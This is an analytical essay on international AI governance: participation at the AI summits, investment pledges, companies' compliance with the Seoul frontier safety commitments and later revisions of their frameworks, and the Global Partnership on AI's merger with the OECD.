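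The voters also skewed older than the population. The organisers' figures in *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) show that people aged 55 or over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population, while those under 45 cast 29% and also make up 42%. Men and women voted in fairly similar numbers. The result shows that thousands of people who cared enough to take part wanted stronger rules, but the summit still ended with a non-binding statement.

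### Who got into the room

The Bletchley guest list leaned towards American business. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry bodies on it, half of them headquartered in the US and 34 of them technology companies. According to her institute, Kak was one of only three civil society representatives at the summit table.

Poorer regions were also poorly represented at first. The British government's list of participants for Seoul, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names 20 governments, of which only Rwanda's is African and none is Latin American. The list is an imperfect guide to who took part, since it omits Mexico, which endorsed the ministers' statement. Still, it fits the complaint in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) of a "glaring absence" of leadership from Africa, Asia and Latin America before India hosted. Some reform proposals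 would keep this imbalance. Velasco and colleagues want the summits to include the Global South's perspectives, but one core group they suggest, made up of 15 countries and the EU, has no African or Latin American members.

New Delhi was by far the most open summit, although estimates of its size vary. Brookings puts attendance at 300,000, half the figure on the Indian government site. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said more than 500,000 people had come, according to Deccan Chronicle's *$250 Billion Infra Commitments Secured at AI Summit* (2026). Some of the gap may come from counting visits instead of people.

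The event organisers were less varied than the people who attended. In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, Gupta (2026) analysed the summit's 793 public events by organiser. Government bodies helped to organise about 40% of them, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%, which leaves about 200 events for everyone else. Chief executives had a roundtable and leaders had a plenary, but trade unions and human rights groups had no equivalent. Gupta founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group that often opposes the government, and published the count the day before the summit opened. The count doesn't show what the events covered, and a government body could run a session on discrimination.

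Access to the leaders is a more telling measure. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the organisers did not let civil society in on the day Modi spoke, when heads of state and senior executives attended. (This is Elonnai Hickok, not the Merve Hickok who criticised the American delegation.) But they also credit India with setting up working groups and including civil society sessions in the official programme, and they held their own event alongside the summit for over 400 people. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, also report the exclusion and cite Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House office that Kratsios now runs. Nelson praised India for holding the first summit that was not invitation-only, but noted that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start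 of Ramadan. Her own panel was in a distant room, in the last session of the last day.

| Meeting | Participants | Access for civil society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 100 | Invitation only, three representatives at the summit table |
| Paris, 2025 | Almost 1,000 on the first day | Steering committee and working groups beforehand, restricted access to the main summit |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 300,000 to 600,000, depending on the source | Open to the public, but no civil society on the day leaders and executives gathered |
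| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, 2026 | Over 3,000 | Open consultations beforehand, a multistakeholder plenary at the event |

The UN figure is from CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026), which also counts more than 1,000 outside organisations, including industry. But state-led meetings are not always more balanced. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to lunch with the G7 leaders. A month later, heads of state sat with executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft at the first meeting of a new commission linked to the UN's telecommunications agency. Companies have privileged access to leaders in both kinds of forum, probably because they control the technology and the money.

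### The investment pledges

Vaishnaw announced that the New Delhi summit had secured over $250 billion in pledges for infrastructure, plus about $20 billion in venture capital and similar funding, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Summit has attracted $250 bn investment for infrastructure* (2026). The totals are not firm, since an official statement on 2 March put expected investment at over $200 billion, even though that figure also covered models, hardware and applications.

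More than four-fifths of the minister's infrastructure total would come from two Indian conglomerates. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035, according to The Morung Express' *Over $200 billion to be infused in creating AI-related infra in India* (2026). Vaishnaw was optimistic that more than $200 billion would arrive within two years, India's Press Information Bureau reported, but if Reliance and Adani spend at an even pace, they will have invested only about $50 billion by then.

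The pledges are better evidence of what the host wanted people to notice than of the summit's effect on investment, because a company that already plans to build data centres has good reason to wait a few weeks and announce them beside a prime minister. In Paris, investors promised France €109 billion, while a new foundation for public interest AI started with $400 million, according to Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit*. The comparison is rough, since data centres cost far more than grants, but the foundation started with less than 0.5% of the amount promised to France.

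### Being present and having influence

Civil society was more visible at the two most recent summits than at Bletchley, but there is little sign that it changed the main decisions. Elonnai Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite civil society to speak on panels but mostly leave it out when they set the agenda or decide the outcome. Komaitis (2025) made a similar complaint about Paris in *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities*, comparing the prestige of hosting a summit with that of hosting the Olympics.

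One likely reason is bargaining power. A government can refuse to sign, as the US did in Paris, and a company can withhold investment or cooperation on testing. A charity can only stay away, and the host may not mind if it does. Before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* asked whether critics of the industry should engage with the event at all, since campaigns against particular laws or data centres might achieve more.

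There is at least one plausible case of influence. At the Paris summit, companies backed a pledge on AI at work that covers, among other things, the people who label and clean training data. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies founded, reports that its own guidelines on such work informed the pledge. Its account is first-hand, because the writer sat on the summit's steering committee, but it is self-interested. The pledge is voluntary, so even if the guidelines did influence its wording, that influence may not have helped any workers.

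Better evidence would be a dated submission asking for something the host had not planned, followed by drafts in which the request appears. A tally of recommendations that a host carried out is weaker, because it can include things the host meant to do anyway. Hosts could help by publishing the submissions they receive and their reasons for accepting or rejecting them, as regulators often do with draft rules. Elonnai Hickok and colleagues point out that the summits have no standard procedure for this. Minutes of the meetings where officials chose the themes would be even more useful, but hosts are even less likely to release them.

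Switzerland could supply some of this evidence before the Geneva summit in June 2027. Its environment minister, Albert Rösti, called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process in AI governance (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). If the Swiss hosts published early drafts and the comments on them, outsiders could check for the first time whether anyone other than a government had changed a summit text.

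## Whether companies kept the commitments they made in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 are fairly easy to check, unlike anyone's influence on a summit declaration, because the companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit. Twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed have published one, most within days of the deadline. The frameworks are weak by the standards of other dangerous industries, and companies have since loosened many of the promises in them.

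### What the companies promised

The commitments consist of three outcomes, divided into eight numbered paragraphs. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The first outcome, on managing risk, contains most of the substance. Each company promised to assess its frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, check whether its models had crossed them, and explain which safeguards would keep the risk below them. It would say what it planned to do if a model reached a threshold anyway. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

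The second outcome is accountability, which mostly means giving people inside the company clear responsibilities and enough resources. The third is transparency. Companies promised to report publicly on how they were carrying out the commitments, though they could share sensitive details with governments instead of publishing them. They also had to explain what part, if any, outsiders played in assessing their models.

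Companies were to demonstrate all this by publishing a framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each could choose its own thresholds, and the signatories noted that their approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve", as long as they publicly explained the changes and their reasons.

The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The British government added more names to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists four companies that joined after Seoul: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. METR, a research nonprofit, came up with the idea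 of such frameworks in 2023, so it has some stake in their success.

### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, graded the first sixteen signatories just after the deadline. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the watchdog found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project named Meta and xAI among the companies that had not done everything they promised, although both had published something.

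Anyone can check whether a company published a framework, whereas the grades depend on one watchdog's judgement. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that ten of the first sixteen signatories published one. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu published nothing. IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but neither document is quite what the companies had promised. These are probably the six companies with failing grades in the tracker. Of the four later signatories, Magic and NVIDIA published frameworks, while 01.AI and MiniMax did not.

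*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) published a framework. This removes much of what was new about the Seoul commitments, which covered developers from more regions than any earlier agreement. But five of the eight companies that failed to publish were not Chinese, so nationality explains only part of the failure.

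*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of these frameworks and in September 2026 still found only twelve developers with one. In its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no framework and urged Mistral to publish one. By then both companies were well over a year late and had faced no penalty beyond poor ratings from watchdogs.

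### Would they have published anyway?

According to Zhu's dates, three companies published frameworks before the Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. Google DeepMind may have timed its framework for the summit, but the date alone isn't enough evidence of that.

Naver followed with a safety framework in June 2024 and Magic in July. Magic was not yet listed as a signatory in September, so its framework does not count as keeping a Seoul commitment. That month, in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) counted only four frameworks that met their definition, evidently excluding Naver's.

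No other company published a first framework until February 2025. Then Meta published on the 3rd, G42 on the 6th, Microsoft on the 8th, Amazon on the 9th, xAI (a draft) on the 10th and Cohere on the 11th, the last day of the Paris summit. NVIDIA followed on the 17th.

Six companies in three countries finished the same kind of document within nine days, which is very good evidence that the deadline affected when they published. It is also some of the clearest evidence that any AI summit has changed what companies do.

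But the dates don't show that these companies would have published nothing without the summit. Rules in the EU and California now call for similar documents, so the largest developers would probably have had to write one eventually. If so, the summit only led them to publish sooner. The dates also don't show that companies changed how they build or release models.

All twelve developers with a framework are signatories, while Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published one. Companies chose whether to sign, so this is weak evidence that signing led them to publish. The eight signatories that published no proper framework are better evidence, because they had accepted the same deadline in front of the same governments. The summit most likely set a deadline for companies that were already fairly willing to publish, and had little effect on the rest.

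### Publishing a framework and having a good one

A company could meet the deadline with a document that committed it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed audit so far, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0% for a practice it never mentions, 25% for one it covers partially and 75% or more for one it covers thoroughly. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

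The scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The table also shows METR's December 2025 findings on three elements directly relevant to the Seoul commitments.

| Company | Overall score (Stelling and colleagues) | Capability thresholds (METR) | Conditions for halting deployment (METR) | Conditions for halting development (METR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
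| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median. This is a fairer standard because at least one company has already put each of those practices in writing.

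The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices together score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Banks and airlines have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board risk committees, so AI companies could copy them. In risk analysis, even the best practices together score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods for estimating how dangerous a model is.

The audit has some weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped to write G42's framework, and G42 came third, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. They also scored whether a framework includes a commitment, not whether the commitment is sensible, so a company could earn points for a threshold set far too high. And smaller companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises, since they are less likely to build a model that puts those promises to the test. However, METR read the same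 kind of documents for a different purpose and, reassuringly, found all three elements only in the six frameworks that Stelling and colleagues ranked highest.

Some of these gaps are broken promises as well as signs of poor quality. The Seoul signatories agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model had breached a threshold. Yet every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without defining them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't control, but only half of the frameworks have conditions for halting both development and deployment. It is less clear whether the missing capability thresholds break a promise, because the Seoul text let companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk directly.

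### Whether companies follow their frameworks

Outsiders know much less about whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls outside checks on this "limited", partly because most frameworks are recent and no standard external audit exists. It also describes the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain.

Stelling and colleagues describe a lapse by xAI, which released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's tests and limits. xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the cybersecurity thresholds in xAI's February 2025 draft framework, and the final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. This case doesn't show that other companies behave the same way, but a lapse inside a company would usually be harder to detect than a missing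 document.

At the earlier Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, before the Seoul summit and only six months after Bletchley, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The report does not cover later access.

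### Promises to the White House

Companies might take a promise more seriously when a single powerful government asks for it. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the peer-reviewed paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024.

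The average score was 54%, which matches the best-practice figure above only by coincidence. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had only about five months to comply. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model. Companies averaged 17% on this measure, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

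A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so the company may still have acted. Companies have good reasons to keep security details private, and some signatories mostly don't develop models. The 17% therefore probably understates how well companies protect their model weights, by an unknown amount.

These scores can't be compared with those for the Seoul frameworks because they use different criteria. But the two sets of promises overlap. The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of "current best practices", from testing models with simulated attacks to labelling AI-generated content, that covers the same eight subjects as the White House commitments in the same order. Nine of the first sixteen Seoul signatories had already promised these things to the White House, so for them Seoul mainly added the framework and its deadline.

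Wang and colleagues fault the White House for creating no way to monitor the commitments companies made to it, and for wording them so vaguely that it was unclear what would count as keeping them. They suggest asking companies for a public report after six months. The Seoul deadline worked in a similar way, so it took only days to see which companies had missed it.

The same companies tended to do well on both the White House pledges and the Seoul commitments. The six highest scorers on the White House pledges were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all six published a Seoul framework. IBM and Inflection AI did not publish one, and both scored zero on protecting model weights. With so few companies, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a company's own willingness matters more than whether the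 request comes from a summit or a president.

### How companies have revised their frameworks

Companies that published frameworks before the Paris summit could still revise them later. Zhu tracked 710 separate commitments through twelve framework revisions at seven companies. Of the 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

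That figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. If each addition counts as an improvement, the changes for the better slightly outnumber those for the worse. But a simple count gives a new reporting duty the same weight as a lost promise to stop training, so neither figure shows whether the frameworks became stronger overall.

Some of the individual changes are easier to judge:

- Meta used to rule out releasing a model that its tests rated "high" risk. Since April 2026 it will release such a model if safeguards bring the risk down, a change it stated openly.
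- Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by the example of AI doubling the pace of AI development. In September 2025 it dropped the number, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.
- OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, and its list of changes didn't mention this.

The Seoul signatories had promised to explain such changes. Zhu checked whether readers could learn from a company's own account of a revision that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64% of significant changes, they could not. The figure falls to 30% on a looser test that accepts a vague mention of the general subject. On the stricter test, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. These rates exclude xAI, which made four revisions and published no explanation for any of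 them. That is hard to reconcile with its promise in Seoul.

Anthropic's model Claude helped with the first round of coding, and other runs of Claude models checked it. No human coded the changes independently of Zhu. A second review of the disputed cases lowered the figure on the more generous test from 53% to 30% but changed the other main results by only a few points. These checks can't rule out a bias that the models share.

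The most important revision was Anthropic's. Under its earlier policy, if a model in training became too capable for the security in place, the company would pause until it had better security. In Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic instead promises to delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it is ahead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

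Anthropic said in a public post, quoted by Zhu, that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable". It would keep mapping the risks it thought the whole industry had to address together. The argument for this approach is that a company that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead without making the world safer. But companies that measure themselves by their competitors can all lower their standards together, each pointing to the others. Future of Life Institute reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", and the index reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause.

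Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment is debatable. The promise not to develop or deploy a model with uncontrollable risks has no exception for a company that has fallen behind. But the commitments let signatories change their approaches if they explain why publicly, and Anthropic did so at length. A company can therefore drop the strictest Seoul promise by following the agreed procedure for changes. Even so, Zhu found that, on the stricter test, a reader of Anthropic's explanation would miss 58 of the revision's 86 significant changes. One removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

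### Common limits, proposed outside the summits

No later summit seems to have produced company commitments that auditors follow in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's index tracks whether companies take part in voluntary schemes such as the Seoul commitments, the G7's reporting process and the EU's code of practice, but it includes none from the Paris or New Delhi summits. That omission is only indirect evidence of what companies promised at those summits.

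According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. Each attached heavy conditions, including agreement by companies in both the US and China, and did not say what would trigger a pause or who would make that judgment.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal on 22 November 2026, which Reuters reported the next day in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Developers would agree on "common limits", based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). They would not pass a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's monitors of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it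 writes out before answering.

Perplexity may not work as a common limit because it may not be comparable across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. Each piece is then easier to predict, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it is. Pachocki had suggested using other measurements alongside perplexity, which might help.

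In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki hoped that a first limit would lead to a series of limits that set the pace of further development. He expected new abilities to appear as perplexity falls, and the main current methods of checking a model's behaviour to become less reliable. He therefore also asked developers to agree on shared transparency standards, and on how to evaluate such models and test the safety arguments for them, by the time anyone first uses the models.

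In Seoul each company set its own thresholds, and governments never produced the shared ones they had planned. Pachocki's common limit, so far only a proposal, would fill that gap without needing a summit host. It would be real coordination if developers agreed on a limit and kept to it.

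## What the Global Partnership on AI produced and why it joined the OECD

Unlike the AI summits, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) had members and permanent staff from the start, so its history is a good test of whether a standing multistakeholder forum achieves more than an occasional one. In four years its experts produced dozens of reports and tools, but there are few signs that governments used them, except where a government had paid for the project. GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, which gave it a steadier budget and governments more control over it.

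### A climate panel for AI

France and Canada announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, as *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) recounts. They modelled it on the UN's climate panel, in which scientists review the research so that governments can debate policy from an agreed set of facts. According to Andrew Wyckoff, a former head of the OECD's science and technology directorate, in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), every G7 government except the American one supported the plan at the 2019 summit in Biarritz. He writes that the US joined in 2020, partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China, and that the name changed because the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel.

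The US also wanted the OECD to host GPAI's secretariat and GPAI to be based on the OECD AI Principles. The principles call for transparent, secure and accountable AI that respects human rights. The G20's leaders endorsed a version of them in June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted them. Governments never took up GPAI's own work as quickly or as clearly.

GPAI started on 15 June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain had joined by December, as the membership list in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows. By March 2024 it had 29 members, including the EU. Wyckoff calls this growth GPAI's "most demonstrable success", which reflects poorly on a body that was supposed to produce research and tools.

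A council of governments approved GPAI's projects on the advice of a steering committee that the experts' chair helped to lead. The experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. CEIMIA, a nonprofit centre in Montreal, supported the first two groups, and Inria, a French public research institute, supported the other two from Paris. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) lists 150 experts. Most were scientists (56%), while 21% came from industry, 8% from civil society and 2% from trade unions.

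GPAI never became an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In 2022 its experts still described their job in almost the same words as the IPCC's mandate: assessing the "scientific, technical, and socio-economic information" needed to understand AI's effects. But they spent most of their time on separate projects and did not publish a regular assessment of the science. The international scientific report that came out of the Bletchley summit is much closer to what France and Canada first had in mind.

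### What the experts made and who used it

According to CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025), the Montreal centre had supported 28 projects with 50 deliverables by March 2024, though the report also counts projects the centre ran outside GPAI. Three projects from across GPAI show how far its work tended to get.

Singapore's government was closely involved in a GPAI project on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without seeing the private details in it. Hospitals in different countries, for example, might study an outbreak together without handing over patient records. GPAI's experts chose pandemics and city transport as possible uses. They worked with two Singaporean bodies on a demonstration using data from past pandemics and reported the results in November 2023. Singapore contributed 1.5 million Canadian dollars. The government clearly found GPAI a useful partner,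 but the summary in the OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* names no health ministry that went on to share data this way.

More governments tried out a web portal that small businesses could use to measure how ready they were for AI, read about similar firms and find a suitable supplier. France, Germany, Poland and Singapore used the portal, but only in field tests. The experts wrote in 2022 that it still "needs to be deployed by Members", and a year later their plan for 2024 listed the project as continuing.

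The experts working on social media wanted companies to study whether recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see, change people's attitudes to terrorist content, and to publish the results without exposing anyone's data. The experts said they had successfully pushed for pilot projects in the Christchurch Call, an international effort against such content, and in a related industry forum. But for 2023 they still planned to carry out a study with a social media company, so the pilots had probably made little progress.

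The funding records suggest why some projects got further than others. Britain and Singapore supplied about four-fifths of the outside contributions that CEIMIA lists, which total about 8.6 million Canadian dollars. Britain gave 5.4 million for work on data rights, data-sharing institutions and a database to support carbon neutrality, and Singapore gave 1.5 million. These figures cover only the Montreal centre, but they suggest that GPAI worked less as a partnership of 29 members than as an agency running projects for the few that had something specific in mind, and it may have served those few well.

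### How much the experts' own review shows

GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, written for the 2022 Tokyo summit, reviews the experts' own "delivery and impact" across 13 projects. It defines impact as what a project had delivered and how it contributed to GPAI's priorities and the UN's development goals. A report that nobody read could do well by this definition, so it measures output, in the terms used for the summits, rather than impact.

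Only two of the 13 entries list a member government's involvement among the achievements: the field test of the business portal and the partnership with Singapore, which the experts labelled "government adoption" before the demonstration had taken place. The document also shows signs of haste. It introduces the group on the future of work with a paragraph about the group on responsible AI, and gives two workplace projects the same objectives, word for word.

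The review is still good evidence that the work existed, and its complaints are more informative than its praise. Joanna Shields, who chaired the experts, wrote that it was "vital that Members translate the research herein into practical action", and the experts' main recommendation was for governments to choose projects to adopt. The experts were proud of their work, so they had little reason to admit that governments weren't taking it up unless it was true. But they did have a reason to blame the governments, because the other explanation was that the work wasn't very useful.

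Shields's successor, Inma Martinez, made a much stronger claim in the 2023 report, writing that some of the experts' solutions and advice had been "incorporated into Executive Orders and AI directives". She didn't name any of these orders or directives, so her claim is much weaker evidence of influence than it could have been.

Governments showed most clearly that they valued the experts after the release of ChatGPT. American officials asked for a quick analysis of generative AI, and the experts met with governments to discuss the subject in May 2023. Later that month, the G7 leaders called on GPAI to run practical projects on it. But when officials and experts from 18 countries met in Montreal that September to plan future work, the organisers had to cancel the session on climate change, one of the four priorities the governments had set, because too few people were interested.

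### Explanations for GPAI's difficulties

Wyckoff blames GPAI's structure, budget and mission. He argues that the structure, built around centres in Montreal and Paris, left nobody else a clear way to contribute. "In effect, all the substantive work was overseen and organized by two countries," he writes, so other members felt that GPAI wasn't theirs.

The founders, Canada and France, probably had more control over the partnership's money and staff than over its ideas. They hosted its only two centres until members chose a third, in Tokyo, in December 2023, and they provided the basic funding for projects. But the eight co-chairs of the working groups in 2022 came from seven countries, including India, Slovenia and Singapore, and only three were from Canada or France.

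GPAI's funding was uncertain because it had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Wyckoff says this led to frequent staff turnover, and estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. He also says it is "nearly impossible" for governments to pay for another government's centre. The British and Singaporean contributions to the Montreal centre show that this is too strong, at least for a centre that is legally a nonprofit. However, grants for particular projects don't give a secretariat a reliable income.

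Wyckoff thinks the confusion about GPAI's mission did the most damage. Many experts had joined expecting to advise on policy, but the US and some large European countries insisted that policy belonged to officials meeting in bodies like the OECD, and that GPAI should make practical tools. The experts' 2022 review fits this account, since it offers governments 12 recommendations that few of them had probably asked for. One was to consider "the merits of either a formal AI regulation framework or industry guidelines", which a government could do without changing any policy. Member governments also differed in how they described GPAI. The Government of Slovenia, a founding member, called it an initiative for "policy coordination" in its announcement of the merger, *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024).

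GPAI also competed with the OECD, which was in the same building. In 2020 the OECD launched an AI policy observatory and its own network of experts, who helped it produce a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way of tracking AI incidents. According to Wyckoff, experts who wanted their work to matter were drawn to the OECD instead. He is hardly neutral, having run the OECD directorate involved, but the two bodies' work did overlap, and the merger's designers also gave duplication as a reason for it.

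GPAI's experts, by contrast, thanked the two centres and did not complain that the founders had too much control. Shields wanted governments to give the experts more influence: "We need to trust them, listen to them." The Montreal centre reported in 2024 that it had met or exceeded its targets, although its measures of success included social media followers and impressions as well as the adoption of its work.

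These accounts can both be true. If governments had not asked for most of the work, they would naturally have ignored it, and the experts would have felt neglected. A more independent source, Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024), also points to GPAI's weak American support and China's lack of involvement, which redesigning the centres could not have fixed.

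### The choice members faced in 2024

The merger began because an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD for the OECD to host GPAI's secretariat was due to expire in December 2023. According to GPAI's concept note on its future (GPAI, 2024), members failed to negotiate a replacement during 2023 and extended the arrangement by six months. A working group, initially of 18 members, then met five times between January and May 2024.

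The group put two options to GPAI's executive council on 7 March. Members could keep the existing governance but move the secretariat out of the OECD, or create a joint partnership with the OECD that kept GPAI's name. They chose the joint partnership the same day. Leaving the OECD would have meant finding a new host and new funding, and GPAI had struggled to find funding even when it had a host.

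The note went through several revisions to clarify the role of the expert centres. Science|Business reported that President Macron and Prime Minister Trudeau also discussed GPAI privately at the G7 summit in June. The founders may have been trying to protect their centres, which kept a seat on the new steering group. The executive council approved the final text on 26 June, and ministers had two days to comment before it counted as approved. The secretariat that drafted the note was based at the OECD, so it may not have made the strongest case for leaving.

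Members announced the merger in New Delhi in early July. The OECD (2024) presented it as a way to build "bridges between AI policy development and research". Science|Business wrote that the merger turned GPAI into "just another programme at the OECD", though one in which countries outside the OECD could influence policy.

### GPAI under the OECD

GPAI's main working body is now the Plenary, which meets twice a year to set the work programme, approve publications and admit new members. Ministers meet as the Council to give general direction, and a smaller Steering Group prepares proposals but makes no decisions. The Plenary works by consensus, so members don't normally vote and a single government can block a decision. Businesses, civil society groups, trade unions and the expert centres attend as observers. They can speak but cannot take part in decisions, according to the OECD's *About the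 Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who leads the steering body | The experts' chair was a co-chair | The governments that chair the Plenary |
| Experts | 150 in 2023 | Over 500, including the OECD's own network |
| Expert reports | Published under GPAI's name as the experts' personal views | Carry GPAI's name only if the Plenary approves them |
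| Annual contribution | €54,000 | €20,000 for members that don't pay into the OECD's core budget; OECD countries contribute through that budget |
| Members | 28 countries and the EU | 46 countries and the EU |

The merger gave governments more control over GPAI. Before 2024, governments already had the final say over projects, but the experts helped to lead the steering committee and could publish views that no government had approved. The experts can still run their own projects, but these get no money from GPAI's budget and must use a separate "affiliated" brand. Member governments have three weeks to comment before the experts go ahead.

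Independent work seems to have shrunk since then. The OECD's archive for the data governance group lists 19 documents for 2024, counting summaries and translations, and two for 2025. All of them were planned before the merger. The archive may be incomplete, and experts now contribute to OECD papers that it doesn't cover. The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, has also looked elsewhere for support. For example, Google's charitable arm backed its *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025). A centre that depends on technology companies for money may be no more independent than one that depends on governments.

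Whether the merger made GPAI more effective is harder to judge, but it did solve the easiest problems. The OECD's core budget now pays for the secretariat, and approved work can feed directly into OECD recommendations, which governments use. Countries outside the OECD also benefited from lower fees and equal standing. Singapore, which is not an OECD member, co-chaired the February 2026 Council meeting in New Delhi with South Korea.

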